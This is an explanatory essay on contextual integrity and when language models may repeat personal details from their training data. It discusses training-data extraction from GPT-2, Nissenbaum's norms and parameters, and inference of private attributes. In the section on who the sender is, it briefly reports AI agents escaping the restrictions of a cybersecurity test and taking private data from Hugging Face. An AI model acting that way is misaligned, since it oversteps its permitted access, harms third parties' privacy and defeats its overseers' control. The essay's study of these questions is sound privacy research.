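# Contextual integrity and training data: when may a language model repeat what was shared elsewhere?

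## What is contextual integrity, and how can a model repeat its training data?

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of information science at Cornell Tech, introduced in 2004. She holds that people have privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the social context it belongs to. A doctor can share a diagnosis with the patient without any loss of privacy, but not with the patient's employer. Nissenbaum developed the theory to explain public objections to databases, cameras and online tracking. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, raise a related problem because companies train them on huge collections of text that people wrote for many purposes, and the models sometimes reproduce pieces of that text, including personal details, for whoever is asking.

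In an early case that has become a standard example, a person put a name, postal address, email address and phone number online as contact details for a software project. The text ended up in the web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues queried GPT-2 and got back these details and a fax number, all accurate. They were collecting any memorised text the model would produce, not looking for this person in particular. They masked the details and obtained the person's permission before publishing the example.

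We can call this person the developer and imagine that a model shows the details to a stranger in a chat. Carlini and colleagues counted this case as a violation of contextual integrity, even though nobody had stolen anything and the stranger could have found the same details with a search engine.

### How a phone number gets into a model

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list; a long or unusual word splits into several. Given the tokens so far, the model gives every token on the list some probability of coming next. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these steps:

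Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, and the vertical bar means "given". To produce text, the software picks the next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers inside its neural network. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. (Engineers also call weights "parameters", but that word means something else in Nissenbaum's theory.) Training sets the weights using a corpus of text, which for GPT-2 was 40 gigabytes from web pages that OpenAI found by following links on Reddit. A training program goes through the corpus, about twelve times for GPT-2, and adjusts the weights a little at each step to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, whether the text is a phone number or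 a proverb. Formally, the program minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the actual text.

Training is meant to teach a model patterns that carry over to new text. But Carlini and colleagues observe that the ideal solution to the training task, taken literally, would be to memorise what follows every sequence of words in the training text. A model can memorise particular documents even if its average performance is almost the same on training text and new text. Many people had assumed that large models memorised very little, because memorisation should make a model do much better on its training text, and GPT-2's average loss was only about 10% lower there than on new text.

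Suppose the developer's phone number has ten digits, each of them one token, and ignore area codes. A model that was not trained on the number has one chance in ten billion of getting every digit right, so a correct answer is unlikely to be luck. If training has raised the probability of each correct digit to 0.9, the model produces the full number about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

Memorisation is a model's capacity to produce specific training text because it was trained on that text. Carlini and colleagues give a testable definition. A string is *extractable* if it is the model's most likely continuation of some prompt. It is *k-eidetic memorised* if it is extractable and appears in at most k documents of the training corpus. They add the second condition because some memorisation is harmless and even necessary. GPT-2 completed a San Francisco street address with a correct zip code,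 which is useful and which it could have learned from many pages, whereas the developer's details appeared in only a few.

Extraction means obtaining memorised text by querying a model. It is often an attack, but models can also output memorised text in ordinary use. Carlini and colleagues, for example, found a memorised passage among the sample outputs that OpenAI had published for GPT-3. A model can also repeat a detail without repeating the original wording. It might print the developer's contact block exactly, or it might include the address in a sentence of its own. The term *regeneration* covers both, as long as the detail was in the training data. How often models regenerate personal details is an empirical question, separate from whether it is wrong for them to do so.

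### The four theses

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) presents the theory as four theses. Each adds to the one before, and she allows that a reader may accept the earlier theses without the later ones, for example by accepting only the first.

Helen Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. She chose "flow" as a neutral word for information passing from one party to another, because she found that "share", "collect" and "disseminate" each carried assumptions. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy, because the information is flowing as it should. Her theory does not presume that information should be withheld. Collecting data, leaking it or overhearing a conversation is not in itself a violation.

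Contextual integrity gives Nissenbaum a reply to people who want to "balance" privacy against security, convenience or public health. She argues that they tacitly assume privacy means stopping information, so that every useful flow reduces privacy. If privacy means appropriate flow, a useful flow may not reduce it at all. That seems right, but the conflict returns as soon as two parties disagree about which flows are appropriate.

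Her second thesis is that appropriate flows conform to privacy norms, or at least do not violate them. The norms belong to contexts, by which she means spheres of social life such as health care, education, politics or the family. A context is made up of roles, activities, kinds of information and purposes. In health care, these include doctors and patients, examinations and blood tests, diagnoses and prescriptions, and the aims of curing disease and relieving pain. She considers the aims most important, and readers of her earlier work often overlooked them. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2007) imagined a visitor from outer space who reports home on a hospital and describes only who is there and how they behave. The audience could not make sense of the report without knowing that the hospital's purpose is to make people well.

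A norm in this sense is looser than a rule. It may be written or unwritten, strict or approximate, legally binding or not. People notice norms mainly when somebody breaks one, as when someone passes on the details of a friend's troubled marriage. Other norms require disclosure. The tax authority expects citizens to report their earnings, and a landlord expects some account of a tenant's finances. Nissenbaum insists that such disclosures sacrifice no privacy. She also uses the thesis against the "notice and choice" model common on websites, under which any practice respects privacy if users are notified and can refuse. She holds that privacy depends on the substance of the flow, so clicking "I agree" does not settle whether a practice respects it.

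The third thesis is that a privacy norm has five parameters, and that judging whether a flow respects the norm requires a value for each. The table gives these values for a visit to the doctor and for a case from *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015), in which a mortgage applicant lets the bank see a credit report.

| Parameter | What it fixes | Visit to the doctor | Mortgage application |
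|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whom the information is about | The patient | The applicant |
| Sender | Who passes it on | The patient | The credit bureau |
| Recipient | Who receives it | The doctor | The bank |
| Information type | What kind of information it is | Symptoms | The contents of a credit report |
| Transmission principle | The condition under which it passes | In confidence | With the applicant's signed waiver |

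Changing a single row can make an acceptable flow unacceptable, as when the patient describes the same symptoms to an advertiser instead of the doctor.

The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five. Nissenbaum compares it to a sluicegate. Consent is the best-known example, but information may also pass because the law requires it, because somebody bought it, or because both sides are expected to reveal something. Someone other than the subject may give consent, as a parent does for a child, and a judge's warrant is a related kind of authorisation. Nissenbaum cites a US health privacy rule under which patients need their psychiatrist's prior approval to see their own psychotherapy notes, so someone else decides even though the subject and recipient are the same person.

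Specifying all five parameters can reveal changes that a less complete description hides. Nissenbaum notes that people in the street can see a passer-by who is looking at them, but cannot see who is watching through a street camera. This is her answer to defenders of the cameras, who often point out that anyone walking by could see the same people. The type of information is almost the same, but the camera removes reciprocity, which is a transmission principle. She also draws support from two large survey studies she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which all five parameters affected how respondents judged short descriptions of data practices. When a description omitted a parameter, people could interpret it differently.

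Whether five is the right number of parameters is debatable. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth, how the recipient uses the information, because US health and financial privacy rules refer to use so often. By 2019 she was leaning towards agreeing. One of her worries was that a firm can get data by buying the company that holds it, even where the rules would restrict or forbid a transfer between the two. In practice, people already tend to include purpose under another parameter. When Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, describe a patient's disclosure to a doctor, they give "for a medical check up" as the transmission principle, which describes a use at least as much as a condition of transfer. The question has some bearing on language models, because a company that trains a model on text is using that text before any stranger has received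 anything.

So far the theory only describes whether a flow of information follows established norms. In two of Nissenbaum's hypothetical cases, a priest reveals a confession and the US Census Bureau hands raw data to the immigration authorities. Both flows depart from an established norm, which she calls a prima facie violation. Because this test alone would make every new practice wrong and every old one right, her fourth thesis concerns whether a norm is legitimate. She judges this in three layers: the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and the functions, purposes and values of the context itself. This assessment is the CI heuristic. It starts with a presumption in favour of the established norm, which a new practice can overcome by doing better on these counts.

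Medical confidentiality shows why Nissenbaum wants the third layer. Patients have an interest in keeping their records from employers, and employers have an interest in hiring healthy staff. An analyst could weigh these interests indefinitely, so she also asks how disclosure would affect health care. Patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors, change doctors repeatedly or stay away, which harms other people's health as well as their own. The third layer can also count against the individual patient. For example, the purposes of health care support a doctor overriding confidentiality to report an infectious disease to public health officials.

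An obvious objection is that established norms may simply be the ones that suited powerful people. Nissenbaum presumes that an old norm reflects a settled compromise between many interests, but grants that critics may find this naïve. She hopes that the three-layered assessment will expose a bad norm as readily as it defends a good one, but she doesn't argue that it will, and much depends on who carries out the assessment.

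With new technology, a flow may break no norm because none exists yet. In *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider distinguish three results of comparing a flow with the norms of its context. The flow may conform, which ends the analysis. Otherwise, it may breach a norm, or there may be a lacuna, meaning that no relevant norm covers it. Breaches and lacunae both call for evaluation.

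The verdict of Carlini and colleagues on the developer's case therefore seems hasty. They hold that memorisation infringes privacy if it causes data "to be used outside of its intended context". But using data outside its context does not necessarily break a norm. They do not say which norm of software development the output broke, or ask whether breaking it could be justified. Nobody would expect a computer security paper to do this at length, and the verdict may well be correct, but it does not follow from Nissenbaum's theory without those steps.

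### Earlier versions and the "four tenets"

Nissenbaum's earlier writings divide the theory differently, which has caused some confusion. The first version, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004), had two kinds of norm, and a breach of either violated contextual integrity. The first kind required the gathering and spreading of information to be appropriate to the context. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a medical setting, where details of one's physical condition are appropriate but one's salary is not. The second kind, "norms of distribution", governed how information could travel from one party to another, for instance in confidence.

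The two kinds of norm merged when Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, translated parts of the theory into formal logic in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006). Nissenbaum explained the following year that the type of information and the terms of its transmission had turned out to play equivalent roles, as parameters of a single norm.

Later lists of parameters differ mainly in how they count them. The Economist's *The Logic of Privacy* (2007), which introduced the theory to a wider public, gives "four classes of variable": the context, the capacities in which people act, the types of information and the principle of transmission. Nissenbaum's 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, in excerpts collected by the university networking consortium Internet2, has the same four as "context, actors, attributes, and transmission principles", where attributes are types of information. Her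 2015 article counts three, because it treats the context as the background that determines the values of the others. The 2019 article counts five, because it splits the actors into subject, sender and recipient.

The "four tenets" in recent machine-learning papers are not on any of these lists. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's tenets, numbered T1 to T4, are the four theses of the 2019 article. Confusing the two sets of four matters because identifying a context, its actors, the attributes and the transmission principle only describes a flow. An analyst still has to compare that flow with a norm and ask whether the norm is a good one.

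### Privacy as secrecy and privacy as control

Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, present contextual integrity alongside two older rival theories of privacy. Ruth Gavison defines privacy as a limit on other people's access to a person, with secrecy as the clearest example. Charles Fried defines it as the control people have over information about themselves.

Both views have trouble with the developer's case. If privacy is secrecy, the developer had no privacy to lose, because anyone could already read the phone number on the web. That answer is at least clear, but it is the same whether a fellow programmer calls about a bug or a model recites the number to someone with no interest in the software.

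Control can be read in two ways here, and neither fits how people ordinarily treat contact details. On the first, the developer exercised control by posting the details and has no grounds for complaint about what came after. On the second, control continues after posting, so every repetition without permission is a wrong, even when a colleague forwards the number to a user who needs help.

Nissenbaum argues that control is one transmission principle among many. It matters a great deal where a norm calls for it, but in other settings, such as tax returns and the reporting of infectious diseases, information properly flows whether or not the subject agrees. According to the passages of her 2010 book that Internet2 reproduces, the right to privacy is a right to live in a world where expectations about the flow of information are mostly met, provided those expectations fit the wider principles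 of social life. It is not a right to control personal information or to have access to it restricted.

The older views are easier to apply than contextual integrity. A programmer can check whether a string appears on the public web, or whether a user ticked a box, but someone applying contextual integrity has to know the norms.

### Why a context is not a prompt

In machine learning, "context" usually means the text a model has available when it produces the next token, such as the user's question, the earlier conversation, and any attached documents. In Nissenbaum's theory, contexts are spheres of social life as broad as health care or education. Using the same word for both has caused confusion. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine works that apply her theory to language models and found that most treated context as the local setting of a particular task, with its own users and instructions,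 rather than as a social sphere.

In 2012 the Obama White House proposed a privacy principle called "Respect for Context", and Nissenbaum complained that "context" was a "mercilessly ambiguous" term. She separated four meanings used in the debate: a technology platform, an industry sector, a business model and a social domain. If the context is a company's business model, the company decides what respecting it means. She argued that only the social domain meaning would take policy beyond business as usual. By the same reasoning, a chatbot is not a context, because people bring it their symptoms, their homework and their quarrels with the landlord, which belong to different social domains with different norms.

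Nissenbaum also warns against thinking of contexts as physical places, even though hospitals are associated with health care and schools with education. A doctor who advises a patient over the phone, for example, is still practising medicine.

The source context is where the developer's details were first shared. Here it is software development, which involves maintainers, contributors and users and aims to make the software work. The output context is the sphere that the stranger's exchange with the model belongs to. Suppose two people type the same question, asking how to reach the person who maintains the project. One has found a security flaw and wants to report it, while the other has a grudge. The model receives the same tokens and computes the same probabilities for both, but the recipients stand in quite different relations to the developer. A prompt can contain clues about the sphere,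 such as a mention of the flaw, but they cannot settle which sphere it is, because the person with the grudge can mention a flaw too.

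## Who sends what to whom when a model states a personal detail?

The developer's phone number passed between several parties before a stranger could read it in a chat. Comparing the chat only with the original post leaves out the transfers in between, and two people who both dislike the outcome may be objecting to different transfers. Nissenbaum asks for all five parameters for every transfer, so each one needs its own description.

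In the table below, the lab is the company that trains the model, and the operator is the company that offers the chatbot to the public. They may be the same firm. The subject is the same person throughout, but their role can change. An asterisk marks a value that differs from the one in the row above.

| Step | Subject | Sender | Recipient | Information type | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
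| Posting | The developer, as maintainer | The developer | Users of the software, and anyone else who opens the page | Contact details for a project | Offered openly, so that people can get in touch about the software |
| Crawling | The developer, as maintainer | The website* | The organisation that runs the crawler* | The text of a web page* | Automatic copying, without asking* |
| Dataset release | The developer, as one of millions of people in the data* | The crawling organisation* | Labs, and anyone else who downloads the dataset* | A few lines in a bulk collection* | Download on the dataset's terms* |
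| Training | The developer, as one of millions | None* | None* | Sequences of tokens* | The lab's own use of its copy* |
| Answering | The developer, as a named individual* | The model, the lab or the operator* | The stranger* | A person's phone number and address* | On request, to any user* |

OpenAI gathered the web pages for GPT-2 itself, so in the original case the details did not pass through a dataset release. Many later models learned partly from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that a separate organisation maintains. For those models, the dataset release is an additional transfer of the details.

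Crawling changes four of the five values, although the text on the page stays the same. Defenders of crawling can reply that the page was open to everyone, but Nissenbaum rejects similar reasoning about supermarkets. Ten people who each glance into a shopper's trolley on a different occasion see the same things as one company that records the contents all ten times. She argues that the two are still not equivalent for privacy, because the recipient is different.

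Some of the asterisks depend on how an analyst words the values. If the chatbot offers the number for reporting a bug, the information type is still contact details for a project. If it prints the same number next to a name and a home address, with no mention of the software, "a person's phone number" is the better description. Nissenbaum wants analysts to name types of information in the vocabulary of the context. That limits the choice of words, but two careful people could still fill in the table differently.

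### Collection, training or output

Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about which of these steps, if any, wrongs the developer. Friedl and Nicholas (2024), in *Regulating Large Language Models*, report on a meeting of 27 scholars and digital rights advocates where a legal expert said that training on private data and outputting it are separate ways of violating privacy. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, ask at what point between training and later use a technical weakness becomes a violation.

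Suppose a company crawls the project page and stores the copy but never trains a model. The company could still sell the details that the developer offered to users of the software, or a thief could steal them. But search engines copy the same page, and few maintainers mind that people can find their project. If copying alone broke a norm, search engines would have been breaking it for decades. The objector has to explain how this crawl differs from a search engine's, and the obvious difference is what the company intends to do with the copy.

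Now suppose the company trains a model that memorises the number, but never allows anyone to query it. KC and colleagues describe two views of this case. On one, memorising personal data is already a form of processing and needs a legal justification whether or not anything comes out. On the other, the model resembles a filing system that nobody has broken into, and the danger has not materialised. They take a middle position, in which memorisation needs a justification and the harm becomes more serious as the information becomes accessible outside its original context. Contextual integrity gives the developer little basis for complaint, because nobody new has learned the number and so there has been no inappropriate flow. The developer could still object to the risk or to the use of the page for training.

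Once the stranger gets an answer, information has clearly passed from one party to another. It also starts to matter at this step whether the person asking has found a security flaw or has a grudge. But an operator who looked for violations only in the model's output would discover them one conversation at a time, after they happened, if at all. Nissenbaum considers it untenable to wait for clear breaches to surface, since companies that work with large datasets usually have a good idea of what they can get out of the data.

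KC and colleagues doubt that the wrong has to occur at a single step. They compare the problem to gossip. A person tells a friend a secret, the friend mentions it at a dinner, and a guest repeats it to the person's employer. Each conversation may be unremarkable, but together they carry the secret to the one place where it does damage. KC and colleagues call a harm "compositional" if every step is lawful on its own, every step is necessary, and the chain as a whole breaks the norms of the original setting, with a real effect on the person. The developer's case fits this definition poorly because, although the model could not have printed the number without the crawling and the training, the stranger could have found it with a search engine. The definition would fit better if the developer had taken the page down years ago and the model were the only place left to find the number.

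The most defensible reading is that any breach occurs when the model states the detail, and that someone could have prevented it during collection or training. Collection can also break a norm on its own. If members of a patients' forum have agreed to keep what they read to themselves, a crawler violates that condition as soon as it copies the forum.

### Is training a flow or a use?

The training row of the table doesn't describe a flow, because a flow needs two parties and training involves only the lab. The lab processes its own copy of the page on its own computers, and the resulting weights are not a person or an organisation. If the lab rents its computers, the text also passes to a cloud company, but that is hardly what people object to. Publishing the weights does create a flow, because anyone who downloads them can query the model for whatever it has memorised.

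An analyst with only five parameters therefore has nothing to evaluate at the training step. Datta's proposed sixth parameter, use, would fill this gap. US health privacy law, for example, requires a patient's authorisation for "any use or disclosure" of psychotherapy notes, with an exception when the therapist who wrote them uses them for treatment. A clinic can break this rule without sending the notes to anyone. In *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, Datta, Blocki and colleagues built a formal system that can describe uses of information as well as transmissions.

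If norms included a use parameter, the developer's norm might be that people may take the contact details to get in touch about the software. Training a model on them would then be a breach even if nobody queried the model. Training resembles the company takeovers that made Nissenbaum more sympathetic to Datta's proposal, because in both cases the information stays where it is while somebody puts it to a new use.

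It is hard to specify what use a lab makes of the page. In a clinic, "treatment" is specific enough to guide a decision. "Training a language model" is too broad, because it covers both memorising the phone number and learning from the same page how English speakers ask for bug reports, which hardly anybody would object to. The alternative is to count every later conversation as part of the use, but nobody can list those in advance. With a use parameter, an analyst could object to training but could not identify which training is objectionable.

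*Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) offers another way to bring training into the analysis. It adds "transmission properties", the technical methods by which information passes, to the description of a flow. Its worked example is the US Census, where the bureau can protect people by swapping some records between places or by differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that no single record affects the published figures much. The paper suggests that machine-learning techniques could be transmission properties too. Training would then be a property of one long flow from the project page to the stranger, and a flow that used a training method that led to memorisation would differ from one that used a method that did not. This seems to describe the developer's complaint better than a blanket objection to training does, but it offers no way to criticise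 the locked-away model, since that model is not part of any flow.

### Who is the sender?

Friedl and Nicholas divide the chatbot business into at least five layers: companies that assemble data, supply computers, train models, host them and build applications. KC and colleagues narrow the parties who could be disclosing a personal detail to the company that made the model, the company that offers it to users, and the user who asks.

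Nissenbaum identifies senders by the capacity in which they act, such as physician, priest or friend, because that capacity brings duties and expectations. A physician who repeats a diagnosis at a party, for example, betrays the patient. A model is a natural candidate for the sender because it produces the words on the screen, but it has no such capacity until people put it to work as, say, a tutor or a receptionist.

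The lab has a stronger claim to be the sender, because it chose the training text and could have taken the number out. But if it supplies the model to other companies, it may know nothing about the stranger or even the product the stranger is using.

Suppose two operators build chatbots on the same model, and both chatbots give out the developer's phone number. One operator runs a help desk for users of the developer's software, and the other sells a service for looking people up. The help desk is doing roughly what a volunteer on the project would do, while the look-up service is acting as a data broker. The lab, the model and the phone number are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the operator. This makes the operator the best candidate for the sender.

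This works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, whose operator doesn't act in any particular capacity. The problem is older than chatbots. In a review of computer science papers that use contextual integrity, included in Benthall's *Context, Causality, and Information Flow* (2018), Benthall, Seda Gürses and Nissenbaum found that platforms spanning several social contexts challenge a theory that assigns norms to separate spheres. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, want companies to answer for the capacities in which they act, as lawyers and teachers do. The operator of a general chatbot would then need to follow medical norms in one conversation and software development norms in the next. That is demanding but not absurd, since village shopkeepers who also run the post office have long done something similar.

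An alternative is to borrow norms from a familiar sender, such as a search engine. Friedl and Nicholas suggest this comparison and ask whether a link to the source website would make it more appropriate to present personal information. It probably would in the developer's case, because a search result leads the stranger to a page that makes clear what the phone number is for, whereas a chatbot can give the number without that context.

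The user is normally the recipient, and becomes a sender only by passing the answer on. Sometimes there is no user. KC and colleagues discuss a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped the restrictions on an internal cybersecurity test, got into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face and retrieved a small amount of private information that nobody had asked them for. KC and colleagues hold that those who set the purposes and means of the agents' activity should be responsible, which fits the view that the operator is the sender.

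### The norms as a logical formula

Another way to find out how well a model fits the theory is to write the norms down formally. Barth and colleagues did this in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, so that a computer could check flows against norms. With some details left out, their central condition applies at all times to every sender p₁, recipient p₂, subject q, message m and information type t:

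send(p₁, p₂, m) ∧ contains(m, q, t) → (φ₁⁺ ∨ … ∨ φₙ⁺) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ … ∧ φₖ⁻)

The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and → means "if … then". The left side describes a flow in which p₁ sends p₂ a message containing information of type t about q. On the right, each φ⁺ is a positive norm, which allows flows of a certain kind, and each φ⁻ is a negative norm, which restricts them. A flow complies if it satisfies at least one positive norm and all the negative ones. The norms themselves have these forms:

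- Positive: inrole(p₁, r₁) ∧ inrole(p₂, r₂) ∧ inrole(q, r) ∧ (t ∈ T) ∧ ψ
- Negative: inrole(p₁, r₁) ∧ inrole(p₂, r₂) ∧ inrole(q, r) ∧ (t ∈ T) → ψ

Here inrole(p₁, r₁) means that p₁ is acting in role r₁, T is a set of information types, and ψ is the transmission principle, which can refer to past or future events. A negative norm about doctors has no effect on a flow between plumbers, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false.

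Datta and colleagues give a medical example with two positive norms. A hospital may send health information to the patient's doctor for treatment, or to anyone if the patient has already consented to that transmission. If the hospital sends blood test results to the patient's employer without consent, neither norm is satisfied, so the formula is false.

Suppose that software development has one positive norm about passing on a maintainer's details, under which a contributor may give them to a user who wants to report a problem:

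inrole(p₁, contributor) ∧ inrole(p₂, user) ∧ inrole(q, maintainer) ∧ (t ∈ contact-details) ∧ wants-to-report(p₂)

Now let p₁ be the chatbot's operator and p₂ the stranger. The operator is not a contributor, so the norm is not satisfied. There is no other positive norm to satisfy, so the answer counts as a violation even if the stranger has found a serious security flaw.

This verdict comes more from the form of the condition than from anything about chatbots. The condition is a series of statements joined by "or", which is false when none of them is true, so any flow that no norm expressly allows counts as a violation. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider would call such a flow a lacuna and then evaluate it. If every lacuna counted as a violation, almost any new technology would fail the test as soon as it was introduced.

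A more cautious analyst could say that the operator's role is unknown. Datta and colleagues' system allows for this by treating statements as true, false or unknown. Their audit algorithm checks as much of a policy as the records permit and returns the remaining conditions for a person to settle. They ran it on simulated hospital logs against the entire US health privacy rule. Applied to the chat, it would return questions such as whether the stranger uses the software and wants to report a problem. A hospital can check its staff records to find out who is a doctor, but a chatbot's operator has no comparable records, and the stranger can lie.

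A model also fits the logic badly in other ways. Datta and colleagues assume that the sender tags each message with the type of information it carries and the person it is about. A model prints digits without tags, so another program has to recognise them as a phone number and work out whose it is. Their system also tracks what each agent knows, updating this when a message arrives. A person usually either knows a phone number or doesn't, but a model may produce it on some attempts and not on others, and there is no obvious success rate at which that counts as knowledge.

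*Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2015) objects more broadly that Barth and colleagues assume explicit norms, well-known contexts and a specific role for each participant, all of which social networks lack. General chatbots lack them too. Barth and colleagues' method has done well where these features exist. *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016) credits later researchers with the first complete formalisation of the disclosure clauses in two US privacy laws, one for health care and one for finance, where legislators had already written the norms down.

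### Are weights too meaningless to have norms?

So far, the phone number has been the same kind of information when shared and when repeated. Nissenbaum's 2019 article is mainly about cases where the information changes along the way. She describes a food chain of data, in which people derive higher-order data from lower-order data. In an old example from Ruth Gavison, a priest at a party remarks that the first person who confessed to him was a murderer. Another guest then greets the priest and reveals that he was the first to confess to him. Together, the two remarks identify the guest as a murderer, though neither does so alone. Data analysis draws such inferences on a large scale, as when the retailer Target used purchase records to identify pregnant customers.

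Nissenbaum rejects the assumption, common among companies, that holding lower-order data legitimately leaves them free to derive whatever they can from it. She compares this to defending a fertiliser bomb on the grounds that each of its ingredients is harmless. In her view, whether a derivation is possible has no bearing on whether the resulting flow is acceptable, so an analyst has to judge the flow separately. She doesn't claim that the norms for pregnancy automatically apply to shopping lists. Sometimes the answer is to restrict the lower-order data, as the United States did when it limited the circulation of Social Security numbers after people saw how they helped fraudsters.

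Nissenbaum calls the data at the bottom of the chain data primitives, such as the electrical pulse from a mouse click, a GPS coordinate or a motion sensor reading. She compares them to an impression in wet sand, which a walker might recognise as a footprint and a tracker as the footprint of an escaped prisoner. Privacy norms concern patients, diagnoses and confessions, so they don't cover primitives until somebody interprets them. Readings of temperature, light and movement can show who is in which room, yet Nissenbaum describes a puzzled manufacturer of "smart" building controls who insisted that privacy had no place in the design because the system recorded nothing else.

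Model weights look like an extreme case, because a single weight in GPT-2 is a number that means nothing to anyone, and no one has a norm about it. The developer's phone number reappears only when software combines the weights with a prompt. A lab might argue, like the manufacturer, that it holds only numbers. The legal version of this question is whether weights are personal data.

The resemblance is weaker than it looks because a mouse click acquires meaning only later, whereas the phone number already had a meaning, and norms already applied to it, when the developer posted it. Training turned the number into meaningless numerical values, and a prompt turned them back into the phone number. Encrypting a medical record also makes it meaningless to anyone who reads the file, but it doesn't cancel medical confidentiality.

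Weights also differ from an encrypted copy of the corpus, because no key restores all the text and most of it is permanently lost. And while a click comes from one person, every weight is influenced by a vast number of documents. So it makes sense to apply the developer's norms to a model that can produce the number, but little sense to apply them to any particular weight, or to every copy of the model regardless of what it has retained. Nissenbaum would put the burden on those who process data to show that the output meets people's expectations. For a lab, this would mean finding out what its model can repeat before giving others access to it.

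### Repeated, inferred and invented details

When a chatbot states that the developer lives in Melbourne, the model may have memorised a page that gives the address, worked out the city from other facts, or made the answer up. The wording can be identical in all three cases. Friedl and Nicholas explain made-up answers, or "hallucinations", as statements based on statistical patterns in language instead of on truth.

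Benthall's account of information flow helps to separate them. He defines a flow of information as a causal flow within a wider system of causes, drawing on the philosopher Fred Dretske and the computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect. In his account, an event is informative because of its "nomic associations", or regular, law-like correspondences with other events. Smoke carries information about fire because fires regularly cause smoke. The question about the chatbot is then whether a causal path leads from the developer's real home to the answer, and what lies along that path.

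The table shows what would typically happen if the lab edited the training text, trained the model again and asked the same question.

| Origin of the answer | Causal path from the fact to the answer | If the lab changes every statement of the address | If the lab changes the other clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Through text that states the detail | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |
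| Inferred | Through other facts that go with the detail | There is no statement to change | The answer changes |
| Invented | None | There is no statement to change | The answer may change, but doesn't follow the truth |

A simpler test for an invented detail is whether the chatbot would have said the same thing had the facts been different. It would still have said Melbourne if the developer had always lived in Oslo, so the detail was invented.

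Real cases can be harder to classify. A model may have memorised the address and also have enough clues to infer it, so removing either source alone changes nothing. An invented answer can be right by luck, which is plausible for a large city but very unlikely for a ten-digit phone number. A chatbot might also give the developer's name with somebody else's real phone number. It has then given false information about the developer and disclosed information about the other person, who will probably get the calls. Nobody retrains a large model to check one answer, so the test is mostly useful for clarifying what people disagree about.

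The origin of a repeated detail matters because different contexts have different norms, and the question is whether the flow respects those of its source. Benthall observes that privacy policies sometimes restrict information by its topic and sometimes by its origin, and he uses "origin privacy" for the principle that designers should control a flow according to where the information came from. If the developer's number appeared both on the project page and in a bank's leaked customer file, a model could have learned it from either. A rule about topics would treat the two flows the same, but a causal account could in principle distinguish them by identifying which document caused the model to state the number.

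A model may infer a detail that nobody disclosed. Nissenbaum gives the example of Facebook deducing a user's sexual orientation from their network of friends. If the norm is that Facebook learns this only when the user posts it, the objection to Facebook having the information still applies when the company deduces it. If the model invents a detail about the developer, no information about the developer has flowed anywhere, so there is no violation of contextual integrity, although the false statement can still do harm.

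Many chatbots can now also look things up. In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* by Mireshghallah and Li (2025), ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment hidden in the code of a web page. Pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions. Deleting the page would normally stop the tool from finding the name, whereas a memorised detail stays in the model's weights. Mireshghallah and Li accordingly distinguish a model that works as a data store from one that works as an inference engine or a search engine. They surveyed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with protecting users' chats from direct leaks. Less than 8% dealt with inference, leaks by agents and the gathering of scattered facts combined.

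### Can AI infer everything from everything?

Inference drew wider attention in 2023, when Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models comments by Reddit users and had them guess personal attributes such as the writers' location, income and sex. In one example, a commuter who does not name the city complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. By 2025, Mireshghallah and Li could also point to models that work out precise locations from seemingly anonymous photographs. At the meeting that Friedl and Nicholas describe, participants still disagreed about whether language models could create new private information by combining old facts. The commuter's case suggests that they can, at least if "new" means that nobody had written it down.

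Some privacy scholars have concluded that laws protecting "sensitive" kinds of data are pointless if AI can infer sensitive data from any harmless data. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this abandonment of data categories "privacy nihilism" and give two replies to it.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue that many of the impressive inferences are unsound. They describe a well-known study that paid online workers to complete a depression questionnaire, sorted them into depressed and healthy, and trained a program to predict the label from the colours in their social media pictures. Doctors diagnose depression from interviews, medical history and physical examinations as well as questionnaires. Engelmann and Nissenbaum use the term "conceptual overfitting" for forcing a complicated concept onto whatever data is easy to get. Some projects also chain inferences, for example by using a phone's motion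 sensor to infer how its owner is walking, and then using the walk to infer the owner's emotions, so an error in the first inference makes the second unreliable. They argue that a high accuracy score does not fix these problems if nobody can explain how the data relates to the concept.

This argument is persuasive about photographs and depression but much less so about the commuter. It is easy to see why a remark on hook turns suggests that someone lives in Melbourne, and a person who knew the city could make the same inference. Language models do especially well with clues of this kind because people constantly write about their own lives. Unsound inferences can also cause trouble, since somebody whom a program wrongly labels as depressed may lose a job.

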